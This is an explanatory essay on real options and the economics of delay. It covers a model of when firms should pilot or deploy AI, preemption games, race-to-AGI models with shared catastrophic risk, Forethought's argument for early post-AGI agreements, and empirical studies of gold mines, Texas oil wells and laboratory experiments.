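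Firms that wait to adopt AI may get better systems, but they may learn little about how to use them in the meantime. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, September 2026), a theoretical paper, models this choice over two years. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and he discloses that he may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

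In his model, what a firm earns from AI in a year is its own capability, such as its skill in preparing data and checking outputs, multiplied by the quality of the AI systems on the market. The firm knows today's quality and will learn next year's at the start of that year, whatever it does now. It has three choices:

- It can deploy AI now, at a cost it can't recover. It earns money in both years and becomes more capable, but the system it installs benefits from only a share of the progress made by next year.
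- It can run a pilot, which costs less and earns nothing but also makes it more capable. Next year, it deploys if that is profitable.
- It can wait at no cost, and next year deploy with the capability it has now.

In Tewari's baseline, today's quality is 1, the firm's capability is 0.8 and deployment costs 2. Deploying now raises capability by 0.2, while a pilot costs 0.12 and raises it by 0.4. The table applies his formulas to these figures.

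| Expected quality next year | Share of progress captured if deployed now | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | wait |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | deploy |

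Waiting is best when the firm expects little progress and a system installed now would soon be outdated. Piloting is best when the firm expects more progress but a system deployed today would benefit little from it. Deploying is best when the firm can easily upgrade what it installs, for instance by replacing one AI model with another without redesigning its workflow.

Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment. When expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and an installed system captures a fifth of the progress, the value of deploying now rises by 0.114 and the value of piloting rises by 0.609. To justify deploying now, a firm would have to capture about 0.66 of the progress when expected quality is 1.4, 0.48 at 1.8, and 0.73 at 2.4. Tewari found this U-shape in his numerical examples and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

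If next year's quality becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become more valuable, because the firm can choose not to deploy if quality turns out to be low. The value of deploying now doesn't change, partly because a firm that has deployed has no further choices in Tewari's model. If the model let firms buy a new system after deploying, a firm whose first system captured none of the progress would gain by doing so if quality rose above 3. More uncertainty would then make deploying now more valuable too.

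The case for piloting also depends heavily on how much the firm learns from a pilot. The baseline assumes that a pilot raises capability twice as much as full deployment, although Tewari notes that a firm may learn more from full deployment. If a pilot raised capability by only 0.2, as full deployment does, piloting in the third row would be worth −0.045, and the firm should wait. If the firm learned nothing of lasting use from a pilot, piloting would be worth the value of waiting minus the cost of the pilot.

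Tewari describes his numbers as illustrative and offers no data on real firms. He acknowledges that the model reduces AI progress to a single number, treats the lessons of a pilot as known in advance and assumes that easily upgraded systems cost no more than others. The model also includes competition only as a fixed cost of delay. It therefore shows that piloting can be the best choice under coherent assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold.

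### Pilots in name only

A pilot in Tewari's model builds skill, while a drug trial or an exploratory well provides information. In each case, the first step is worthwhile only if it gives the firm something it would not get by waiting and the firm can stop without losing much more than the step cost.

Managers can call almost any early spending a pilot or an option. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's (2004) warning that not every decision made in stages is a real option. The firm also needs a credible right to continue, a limited loss if it stops, and a real decision to make later. Tewari suggests that the firm decide beforehand which results would lead it to deploy and which would lead it to abandon the pilot.

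The first step can commit a firm to spending more than the step itself costs. Suppose the drug company can run its trial for 10 only if it also signs a factory contract that commits it to 30 of the 50 it would later spend on the launch. The trial still costs 10 and provides the same information, but the company now loses 40 if the drug fails, so starting is worth −14 instead of 10. The trial is worth running only if the company commits no more than 12.5 of the launch cost in advance.

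## What happens to the value of waiting when others can act first?

McDonald and Siegel treated a competitor as a random yearly risk that the firm's opportunity would become worthless. But competitors also choose when to act, and their choice depends on what they expect the firm to do. If two firms are waiting for better conditions, each has to worry that the other will act first.

### Moving slightly earlier

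In *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm that delays adopting a new technology gives up profits but may pay less for it, and the first firm to adopt can profit at its rival's expense. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed the timing of adoption for two firms that can each see whether the other has adopted. They found that the threat of preemption, in which a firm adopts early to stop its rival from adopting first, leaves the leader no better off than the follower.

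Suppose a technology costs 200 today, its price falls by 5 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm earns 10 a year from the technology while it is the only user and 4 a year once a rival has it too. A firm with no rival would wait about 14 years, until the price reached 100, and gain 50 in today's money. With two firms, the second to adopt should wait until the price is 40 and gains 8, while the first firm's gain depends on when it adopts.

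| Price when the leader adopts | Years from now | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 | 26 | 8 |
| 120 | 10.2 | 24 | 8 |
| 160 | 4.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 180 | 2.1 | −6 | 8 |

Each firm would like to lead when the price is 100. But a firm that expects its rival to do so would rather adopt just before it, gaining almost 26 instead of the 8 it would get by following. The rival can reason the same way, so the first adoption moves earlier, to when the price is 160 and leading and following are worth the same. The leader then loses everything it could have gained by waiting for a better moment.

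Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if there is little to gain from moving first, late adoption by both firms can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from it alone. Suppose both firms already earn 4 a year from an older technology. A firm that adopts alone earns 10 and cuts its rival's earnings to 2, and once both have adopted they earn 8 each. If they wait until the price is 40 and adopt together, each firm's earnings, less the price it pays, are worth 88 today. Either firm could get at most 86 by going first, because its rival would soon follow.

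However, each firm has to trust the other to wait. If each expects the other to adopt first, one of them adopts when the price is 100, and both end up with 78, which is less than the 80 they would have had if the new technology had never appeared.

More competitors don't always lead to an earlier first investment. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that with three firms, competition to invest second rather than third can make the second investment happen very early. A firm that wanted a period of monopoly would have to invest even earlier, at a higher cost. If monopoly is only slightly more profitable than sharing the market with one rival, no firm does this, and the first two invest together.

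Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can be enough to preempt all rivals, which ends the race almost as soon as it starts. Whether this happens depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader.

### Many competitors and an uncertain market

The firms in these examples know how the price will fall. When demand is uncertain, waiting also lets a firm learn, and competition can remove that benefit too. In *Option Exercise Games*, Steven Grenadier (2002) modelled several firms that add capacity as demand changes. He found that competition quickly erodes the value of waiting, so firms invest when the NPV is close to zero.

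The effect is easiest to see when the firms are identical, each adds capacity in small steps, and a 1 per cent rise in price always reduces sales by $\varepsilon$ per cent. With $n$ firms, the NPV of a new machine at the moment a firm buys it, as a share of its cost, is

$$\frac{1}{n\varepsilon-1}$$

The table applies this to a machine that costs 100, with $\varepsilon$ at 1.5 and an interest rate of 4 per cent. While nobody invests, earnings have no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent.

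| Number of firms | NPV when a firm invests | Yearly earnings at which firms invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 7 | 8.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.0 |

Part of the fall comes from lost market power, because a monopolist also holds back capacity to keep its price high. More surprisingly, in the last row firms still wait until a machine earns 8 a year, twice the interest on its cost, even though the NPV has dropped to zero.

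John Leahy (1993) showed in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* that a competitive firm that ignores its rivals' future entry still invests at the right time. New firms enter whenever a machine's earnings reach 8 a year, so earnings never go higher. The machine is therefore worth only 100, and the option to wait is worth nothing. A firm that ignores entry thinks the machine is worth 200 and that investing any sooner would have meant giving up a valuable option. It overestimates both the value of investing and the value of waiting, and the two mistakes cancel.

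Entry by competitors limits a firm's earnings in good times but doesn't raise them in bad times. A firm that bought the machine when it earned 6 a year would therefore pay 100 for something worth about 94. So competition can destroy the value of the option to wait without making it wise to invest as soon as earnings cover the interest.

This calculation assumes that each firm takes its rivals' investment plans as fixed. If a firm can discourage rivals by building first, it has a reason to hurry, as in the adoption race.

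In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds studied two firms that can each start research towards a patent that only one can win. She found that under some conditions both hold back, because whichever starts first will set off a race. She compares them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), both firms delay when the patent's value is volatile enough and the research is risky enough.

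In a related result, *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* shows that the only equilibrium for two firms in a growing market is to invest together at the date that is best for society, if demand is volatile enough or its average growth is close to the risk-free interest rate. A prize that goes only to the winner therefore doesn't by itself show that rivals will move early.

### When better information leaves both players worse off

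A single decision-maker can always ignore news, so the prospect of news can't hurt her. Fujii and Ishikawa (2011) show in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions* that the prospect of news can hurt a player when two players affect each other's payoffs.

In their model, two players can each develop a forest now or later. Suppose developing now brings 24 in the first period and either a gain of 80 or a loss of 40 in the second, with equal probability. Players who make the same choices split the result evenly. If only one develops now, it keeps all 24, but a rival that develops later takes three-quarters of the second-period result.

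If no news is coming, both players develop at once and each expects 22. If they will learn the outcome before the second period, a player whose rival develops now would do better to wait, because it can then develop only in the good case and earn 60, for an expected payoff of 30. So both wait, and each expects only 20. Neither wants to go first, because a player that did would expect 14.

The prospect of news lowers the total from 44 to 40. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is also −4 in this example, because the players would do better if they had to choose now or never. Fujii and Ishikawa keep quasi-option value positive by redefining it as the change in the extra immediate payoff the project would need for a player to develop. The payoff is 19 more than needed without news and 6 less than needed with it, so quasi-option value is 25. Under this definition, it no longer measures what information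 is worth to anyone.

They add that an analysis with one decision-maker still suits a competitive market in which no player noticeably affects the others. Outside such markets, an analyst who recommends waiting for news also has to predict how others will respond to the same prospect.

### Two models of a race to artificial general intelligence

Economists have recently applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. In their models, one developer's mistake can also ruin its rivals.

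Tan's model has two risk-neutral players, which he treats as states. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and worth $V$, of which the follower receives a share $S$. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player $D$. The leader and the follower therefore expect

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I\qquad\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage from the disaster appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once $V$ exceeds $I/[(1-2S)\pi]$, however large $D$ is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if $L$ is above zero, which requires a higher $V$ the worse the disaster would be. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

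Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 100. If it is safe, the leader gets the full value of AGI and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following if AGI is worth more than 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 120. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 50, so each player would rather lead. If each player would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, the threshold for preferring to lead stays at 20, while the threshold for a positive expected value rises to 1,020.

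Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The next table relaxes that assumption, with the disaster again costing 100.

| Follower's share of the prize | Leading beats following above | Deployment has positive value above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 120 |
| 20% | 33 | 150 |
| 40% | 100 | 200 |
| 45% | 200 | 218 |

Sharing a little of the prize widens the region slightly, because the second threshold initially rises faster than the first. Sharing more narrows the region, which closes at a share of just over 45 per cent. This is why Tan recommends agreements to share the gains from AGI. The disaster cancels out at any share, but the pressure to deploy early depends heavily on how unequally the prize is split.

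The disaster no longer cancels out if the players differ in how safe they think they are. A player who gives itself a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival 40 per cent would want to lead if AGI had any value, because leading makes the disaster less likely, and the worse the disaster would be, the more reason that player has to hurry.

Tan's comparison leaves out the case in which neither player deploys, because the follower's payoff assumes that the rival already has. If AGI is worth 100 and both players hold back, each gets zero, which is better than losing 10. The result therefore depends on each player expecting the other to deploy soon. Tan defends this by assuming that the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from misaligned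 AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He also doesn't value the option to wait, leaving that for later work, so his model can't show how much the option is worth in a race.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can respond to each other's actions. Both improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, there is a risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. This risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning.

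When the firms have made equal progress, each compares the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still with the hazard rate of disaster. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard exceeds the gain, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to go on alone.

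In one of their examples, a firm's revenue depends on its own technology and its market share. With the numbers they use, firms that always split the market evenly stop when technology reaches 1.0. If a lead wins a larger share, with the sensitivity parameter at 1, technology reaches at least 1.9 and possibly 3.5. Doubling the hazard lowers that upper limit to 1.7.

This is compatible with Tan's finding that the disaster doesn't matter, because Tan varies how bad the disaster would be, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. In Tan's model, too, a lower chance of safety raises the threshold for deployment, because it makes the prize less likely.

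Fudenberg and Koh's results don't depend on winner-takes-all payoffs. Both firms always earn positive profits, and a steeper contest only pushes the ceiling further out. In one of their examples, a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage gain from advancing, and two firms that see each other clearly stop exactly where a monopolist would. Their most alarming results come from poor information and distrust.

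If a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With fast detection, they go only slightly past the ceiling. Distrust is worse, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts a low enough probability on its rival being rational rather than a type that never stops. This holds even if both firms are rational.

Faster detection can do harm over a certain range of speeds, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In one example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. When news takes a little over 2.3 units of time on average, rational firms can agree to stop together at once. When it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they never stop. Each firm has a reason to stop first only when news takes less than about 0.6 units.

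Both papers derive their results from payoffs that the economists chose rather than estimated from data, so neither is evidence about how actual developers behave. Tan places the present race inside his region on a diagram but doesn't measure where it lies. Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. Those remarks are consistent with a coordination problem, but they don't show how quickly the firms could detect that a rival had stopped or how much they trust one another. Fudenberg and Koh also note that their ceiling no longer applies if a firm that stops can later resume, and developers can usually resume training after a pause.

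### Bargains that depend on not knowing

In a race, a player loses by waiting because a rival acts first. Waiting can also do harm when nobody is racing, if it prevents an agreement that both sides would have welcomed. Jack Hirshleifer explained why in 1971, in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*. People can insure one another only while they don't know who will suffer the loss, so information that arrives before they agree can remove the chance to insure.

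Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 and the other 25, and each is equally likely to get the larger harvest. Both dislike risk, and each values a harvest at its square root. Without a deal, each values the gamble as much as a certain harvest of about 56. If they agree to pool their crops, each gets 62.5. But if a forecaster announces who will get the larger harvest before they have agreed, that farmer will refuse to share.

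Both farmers would still gain on average from hearing the forecast, even without a deal, if it let the unlucky one save at least 9 more units of the crop. But they would gain more by signing the agreement first and hearing the forecast afterwards. Hirshleifer's point is therefore more about the order in which to make agreements and learn than about whether to learn.

The harvest figures come from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might prepare for very advanced AI. Forethought argues that some worthwhile agreements are possible only before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. Many people who work on this question want to postpone lasting agreements until afterwards, when everyone will know more and have had time to reflect.

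Its main example concerns the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other, and the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each values resources on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0, so the gamble scores 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000.

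Together, the two sides need only 200 units to be as well off as under the gamble, so a deal leaves a surplus of 9,800. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead, to 6,016 when that side has a 90 per cent chance of winning and 879 when it has a 99 per cent chance. If the odds are even today and both sides expect them to move to 90–10 in one direction or the other, waiting reduces the surplus by 3,784 units on average.

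Forethought shows that waiting never raises the expected surplus, whatever the odds today. If the side that is ahead wants to hold out, the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

The size of these gains depends on the logarithmic scale. If each side valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, and an even split would gain them nothing. Forethought also assumes the two sides agree on the odds. If each were 95 per cent sure of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both.

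Other deals could rest on uncertainty about values. In an example from Forethought, Ava thinks resources would do a hundred times more good if a certain moral theory proved correct, while Ben has no strong moral view. Both give the theory a 10 per cent chance, and each will have 50 units of resources either way. Ben agrees to give Ava his 50 units if the theory proves correct, and Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected resources rise slightly, and the good that Ava expects to do nearly doubles. They need to make the deal before the question is settled, because afterwards one of them would have no reason to trade. An AI system that both trusted might judge whether the theory is correct, though they would first have to agree on which system to use and what to ask it.

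Forethought raises serious objections to its own proposal. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between great powers, and a side that becomes confident of taking everything has a strong reason to break it. The two sides could grow at the same pace and punish small violations, or build AI systems that enforce the terms, but either side might develop a decisive technology in secret. A temporary deal would commit them to less, but they might race to gain the stronger position before renegotiating. For private deals, courts may not enforce a promise to hand over wealth that nobody owns yet.

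The other main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough. They might later see that their reasoning was bad from the start, rather than just regret the result, as anyone who loses a fair bet may. Forethought cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

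To limit the damage, Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting a later judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. It tentatively favours allowing some early deals, and considers resource-sharing between great powers the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve. It also suggests letting early deals settle who owns future resources but not how the owners will use them. The parties could then insure one another while the outcome was uncertain, and still wait to learn more before deciding how to use the resources.

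## Do firms and people wait as the theory says they should?

The investment models describe what a firm should do to make the most money. To find out whether firms behave this way, economists have mostly studied land, mines and oil wells, where each decision is large, hard to undo and easy to date. Some use prices to check whether buyers pay for the chance to wait, and others check whether owners wait longer when the future is harder to predict.

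Vacant land is a simple real option, because its owner can build on it now or later. Quigg (1993) studied about 2,700 land sales in Seattle and found that prices included an average premium of about 6 per cent for the option to wait. That isn't necessarily too low, because land that is nearly ready for building should carry a small premium. In the earlier example of a project that costs 100 and has an investment threshold of 200, keeping the option is worth 12.5 per cent more than investing at once when the project is worth 150, but only about 1 per cent more when it is worth 180.

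However, a premium doesn't measure how long owners wait. It may also include simple option value, if buyers expect rents to rise whether or not they learn anything in the meantime.

### Gold mines that stay open, and stay shut

Shutting a gold mine costs money, and so does reopening it. An owner should therefore keep an open mine running through some losses, and leave a shut mine closed until the gold price is comfortably above the cost of running it. At prices between these two thresholds, open mines stay open and shut mines stay shut, which economists call hysteresis. The less predictable the gold price, the further apart the thresholds should be.

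In *When are real options exercised?* (1999), Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They used company announcements and news reports to separate the mines that closed because gold was cheap from those that closed because of flooding, strikes or exhausted ore. They counted 86 closings for economic reasons and only 10 reopenings.

Between 1988 and 1993, gold fell from about \$470 an ounce to \$330, and the share of workable mines that were shut for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. The next table gives estimates of the probability that a mine is open in a given year. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.

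| Conditions | Mine open last year | Mine shut last year |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| Gold price \$10 higher | 92.8% | 18.3% |
| Variable costs one standard deviation higher | 84.1% | 8.5% |
| Gold price volatility one standard deviation higher | 94.0% | no clear change |

The last row is the most informative about real options. In these estimates, higher volatility lowers the chance that an open mine shuts from 8.5 to 6 per cent. An owner who recalculated the NPV every year and followed it would shut a mine as soon as it stopped making money, however unpredictable the gold price had become. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the volatility effect passed a statistical test at the lenient 10 per cent level in all but one version of the model. For shut mines, the effect had the predicted sign but was too imprecise to support a conclusion, which is unsurprising given that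 so few mines reopened.

Owners also took account of factors that the standard model leaves out. Moel and Tufano found that an open mine was 96.2 per cent likely to stay open if the firm's other mines had average costs, but 92.6 per cent likely if those costs were one standard deviation higher. Shared processing plants don't seem to explain this, because nearby mines mattered no more than distant ones. Moel and Tufano suspect that the cause is the way firms allocate capital. For example, a manager who dislikes laying people off can keep a losing mine open for longer if the rest of the firm is profitable.

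That suspicion is a problem for the whole exercise, because a reluctant manager also produces hysteresis. Moel and Tufano point out that an economist can count anything that discourages closure as part of the cost of closing. Slow closures then fit the model whatever their cause, unless someone measures the closing costs separately. Moel and Tufano had no direct data on those costs, and their two substitutes, the cost of building the mine and whether it was underground, showed no clear effect.

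### Oil wells in Texas

A more demanding test is whether firms respond to uncertainty by the right amount. Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested this with data on 1,150 oil wells drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003. These were infill wells, which firms drill in old fields to reach pockets of oil that earlier wells missed. The cost of drilling is almost entirely sunk. Kellogg kept only fields with a single operator, so no firm had to worry about a neighbour draining the oil first.

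He measured uncertainty by implied volatility, which is how volatile traders expect the oil price to be. Economists can calculate it from what traders pay for options to buy oil. Moel and Tufano had to rely instead on how much the gold price had moved over the past year.

Kellogg found that when expected volatility rose by one percentage point, the likelihood of drilling fell by 3.1 per cent. When the expected oil price rose by \$1 a barrel, the likelihood rose by 4.1 per cent. One point of volatility therefore discouraged drilling about as much as a 75-cent fall in the oil price.

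He then built a model of a firm that chooses the best time to drill, and estimated how closely real firms matched it. On his scale, 0 means firms ignore changes in volatility, and 1 means they respond exactly as the firm in the model does. The estimate was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.06.

This match is remarkable because most of the firms were small, and the median firm drilled only one well in the whole period. Kellogg doubts that such firms solve equations, and suggests that they use rules of thumb that come close to the right answer. They have good reason to time their drilling well. In his example, a well costs about \$413,000 and should produce 17,000 barrels at an expected price of \$30, but the price is very volatile. Drilling at once brings an expected profit of about \$97,000, while the right to drill later is worth \$148,000.

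Much of the evidence comes from a single episode, though. From the middle of 1998, volatility rose and stayed high, while drilling fell and stayed low. When Kellogg allowed for an unexplained lasting change in July 1998, the simple correlation between volatility and drilling was no longer statistically significant. In the full model, the best estimate was still close to 1, but a value of 0.42 fitted the data almost as well. So the firms probably responded to uncertainty, but it is less certain that they responded by the right amount.

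When he replaced implied volatility with the past volatility of oil prices, the estimated response became weaker and less precise. Studies that rely on past prices, such as the gold mine study, may therefore understate how much firms respond. A weak response can also mean that firms react sensibly to their own forecasts, which differ from the market's.

Weekly counts of American drilling rigs since 2012, when fracking was already widespread, again show that drilling is closely related to oil prices and implied volatility. In a later summary, *How Oil-Price Shocks Affect Producers and Consumers*, Kellogg (2014) warns forecasters that drilling may fall further than the oil price alone would suggest if firms expect more shocks.

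But earlier studies of offshore oil fields, gold mines and refineries produced mixed evidence on whether volatility reduces investment, according to Kellogg. In copper mining, economists have found that greater uncertainty encourages investment and lowers the price at which many firms open a mine. Construction time may explain this, because a large mine takes years to build, and in the power station example a long construction time was enough to reverse the effect of uncertainty.

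### Slower responses to demand

Most firms don't sell a commodity with a quoted price, so researchers have to test for caution another way. If firms require more from a project when the future is uncertain, uncertainty should reduce the number of projects they start in response to a given rise in demand. Firms facing more uncertainty should therefore expand less when their sales grow, and also cut back less when their sales shrink.

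Bloom, Bond and van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, found this pattern in a panel of manufacturing firms. In the first year after a change in demand, firms at the upper quartile of uncertainty (where a quarter of firms face more) typically adjusted their investment half as much as firms at the lower quartile (where a quarter face less). If a rise in demand led firms at the lower quartile to invest an extra 4 million that year, otherwise similar firms at the upper quartile would invest an extra 2 million.

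A tax cut meant to stimulate investment may therefore do much less in the first year after a large shock, when firms are unsure what comes next. This doesn't mean that uncertain firms end up with less capital. The estimate measures how quickly firms respond, and Abel and Eberly showed that firms unable to sell their machines can own more of them in the long run.

*Uncertainty and Company Investment Dynamics*, an earlier paper by Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen, found a similar effect among listed British companies. They measured uncertainty by how much each company's share returns varied. This variation is easy to observe for many firms, but share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the revenue a new factory would bring in.

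### Developers with rivals next door

If waiting is valuable only while nobody else can take the opportunity, competition should weaken the effect of uncertainty. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) tested this on 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the volatility of returns lowered the probability of development by 13 per cent, about as much as a 9 per cent fall in prices. The effect of risk specific to the local property market disappeared when a project had many potential competitors nearby.

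This helps to rule out risk aversion as an alternative explanation. Developers who dislike risk should also hesitate when prices are volatile, but it is hard to see why having more competitors would make them less hesitant. A developer who is protecting an option has a reason to stop waiting when others could build first.

It is less clear which model of competition the Vancouver result supports. In Leahy's model of a market with unlimited entry, firms still wait longer when volatility is high. The result fits better with developers hurrying to preempt one another. It could also reflect other features of crowded neighbourhoods, such as easier building sites or better information about what buyers would pay.

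### Other reasons to delay

Uncertainty is not randomly assigned to firms and often arrives with bad news, so a fall in investment after a shock might be a response to either. In 1998, for example, the Asian financial crisis drove down the oil price at about the time that volatility rose. Kellogg could separate the two because he could get the expected price of oil from futures prices and its volatility from option prices. Economists have neither measure for most industries.

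It is also hard to isolate the effect of uncertainty by comparing different firms at the same time. Kellogg cites a survey by Guiso and Parigi (1999), in which Italian firms tended to invest less if their managers reported more uncertainty about demand. But the more uncertain firms may also have been younger, in declining industries, or run by more pessimistic people.

Risk aversion could also cause delay, since an owner who dislikes gambles will invest less when the outcome becomes harder to predict. Moel and Tufano acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a real options model from one with risk-averse owners, because both predict the same closings and reopenings. Oil is a better test because a driller who fears a fall in the price can sell oil in advance through the futures market. The widget firm hedged this way and still had as much reason to wait as before. But hedging doesn't help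 a firm that can't borrow, and lenders may be less willing to finance small drillers when the oil price is volatile.

Many firms also set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return a project needs for approval. High hurdle rates are often taken as a sign that firms value waiting. In the earlier example, where the threshold is twice the cost, a project that costs 100 has to earn 8 a year. Its hurdle rate is therefore 8 per cent, twice the interest rate of 4 per cent.

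But a firm might choose 8 per cent for other reasons. A risk-averse owner might want 4 extra points to compensate for the risk, or a firm short of cash might save its money for its best projects. A head office might also raise the hurdle because it expects managers to exaggerate their forecasts. We can't tell from the level of the hurdle rate which explanation is right.

Firms' behaviour when an opportunity is about to expire would be more revealing. If a firm asks for 8 per cent only because it could invest later, it should accept anything above 4 per cent just before its permit lapses. A risk-averse owner, a firm short of cash or a suspicious head office would still want 8 per cent.

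### Learning to wait in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems because they decide how uncertain the investment is. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, gave people an opportunity that changed value at random and could vanish at any moment. Subjects chose when to pay a fixed cost to collect its current value. According to an earlier draft, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), 69 people took part and each faced the choice in 80 periods.

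Oprea and colleagues varied the trend, the volatility and the risk of expiry to create four treatments. In one, the best threshold was only slightly above the cost, and subjects on average invested close to it. In the other three, where it was better to wait for a higher value, they invested too early. Even so, they waited for higher values in the treatments where the optimum was higher, and by the last 20 periods the average value at which they invested had moved close to the optimum.

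The subjects learned both from investing too soon and from holding on until the opportunity was gone. An example shows why this feedback teaches waiting. Suppose the opportunity costs 100, its value has no trend and the best threshold is 200. A subject who invests whenever the value reaches 150 gains 50. If she waits for 160 instead, she gains 60 about 88 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 12 per cent the opportunity vanishes first and she gets nothing. Waiting therefore earns her more most of the time, and it raises her average gain to about 53.

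Once the value reaches the right threshold of 200, holding out for 210 lowers her average gain from 100 to 99.8. Through trial and error, she therefore learns to raise her threshold towards 200 and has little reason to go beyond it. But the differences near 200 are so small that she would need many attempts to find the threshold exactly.

Risk aversion should make subjects invest earlier in this experiment, because investing gives them a guaranteed sum and ends the gamble. It has the opposite effect on a firm deciding whether to build a factory, because building means taking on risk. In the experimental example, someone who valued each gain at its square root should invest at about 133 rather than 200. Some of the early investment may therefore reflect a dislike of risk rather than a failure to see the value of waiting. But inexperience is probably a large part of the explanation, since practice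 moved subjects towards the threshold that maximises average earnings.

An earlier experiment with 114 students suggests that people can recognise the value of an option without using the option well. Most of the students also invested too early. But when they had to bid against one another for the right to invest, their bids generally reflected the value of waiting, and they bid more when future earnings were more uncertain. This is a reason for caution about the land prices in Seattle, because buyers may pay the right price for an option and then exercise it at the wrong time.

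Most firms don't get 80 attempts at the same decision, but they can learn from other firms' results and hire experienced people, which may be how small drillers in Texas came to follow the theory so closely. This learning works best when decisions are similar and the results arrive soon. A typical infill well produces half its oil within about a year and a half, but a company that builds one nuclear power station may learn very little about whether it should have waited.

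In all these cases, people also knew what they were trying to achieve. The mine owners and drillers wanted profit and were unsure about prices, and the subjects could count the money they gained or lost. The trustee with the old wood has no such measure as long as she doesn't know what the children will care about. If she sells the timber, the fund may grow for twenty years and look like a success before she learns that they wanted the trees. So even if oil firms time their wells perfectly, that is little evidence of how well people wait when they are unsure what to aim for.

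## What changes when the uncertainty is about what people will want?

A planner who decides what a country will be able to produce in thirty years can't be sure what its people will want then. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, explored how to plan with preferences that allow for their own later revision. He explained at a study week of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that a planner might give up some satisfaction today to "leave open more doors". For instance, the planner might build equipment that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised equipment would be cheaper if everyone knew what to make.

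Suppose a country can build a tractor factory for 80, or a general workshop that can make tractors or buses for 100. If people turn out to want buses, a country with only a tractor factory has to spend another 80. The workshop is the cheaper choice if the chance of this is above 25 per cent. Koopmans thought the general idea was hard to formalise, and admitted that his own speculations "did not carry very far".

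### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

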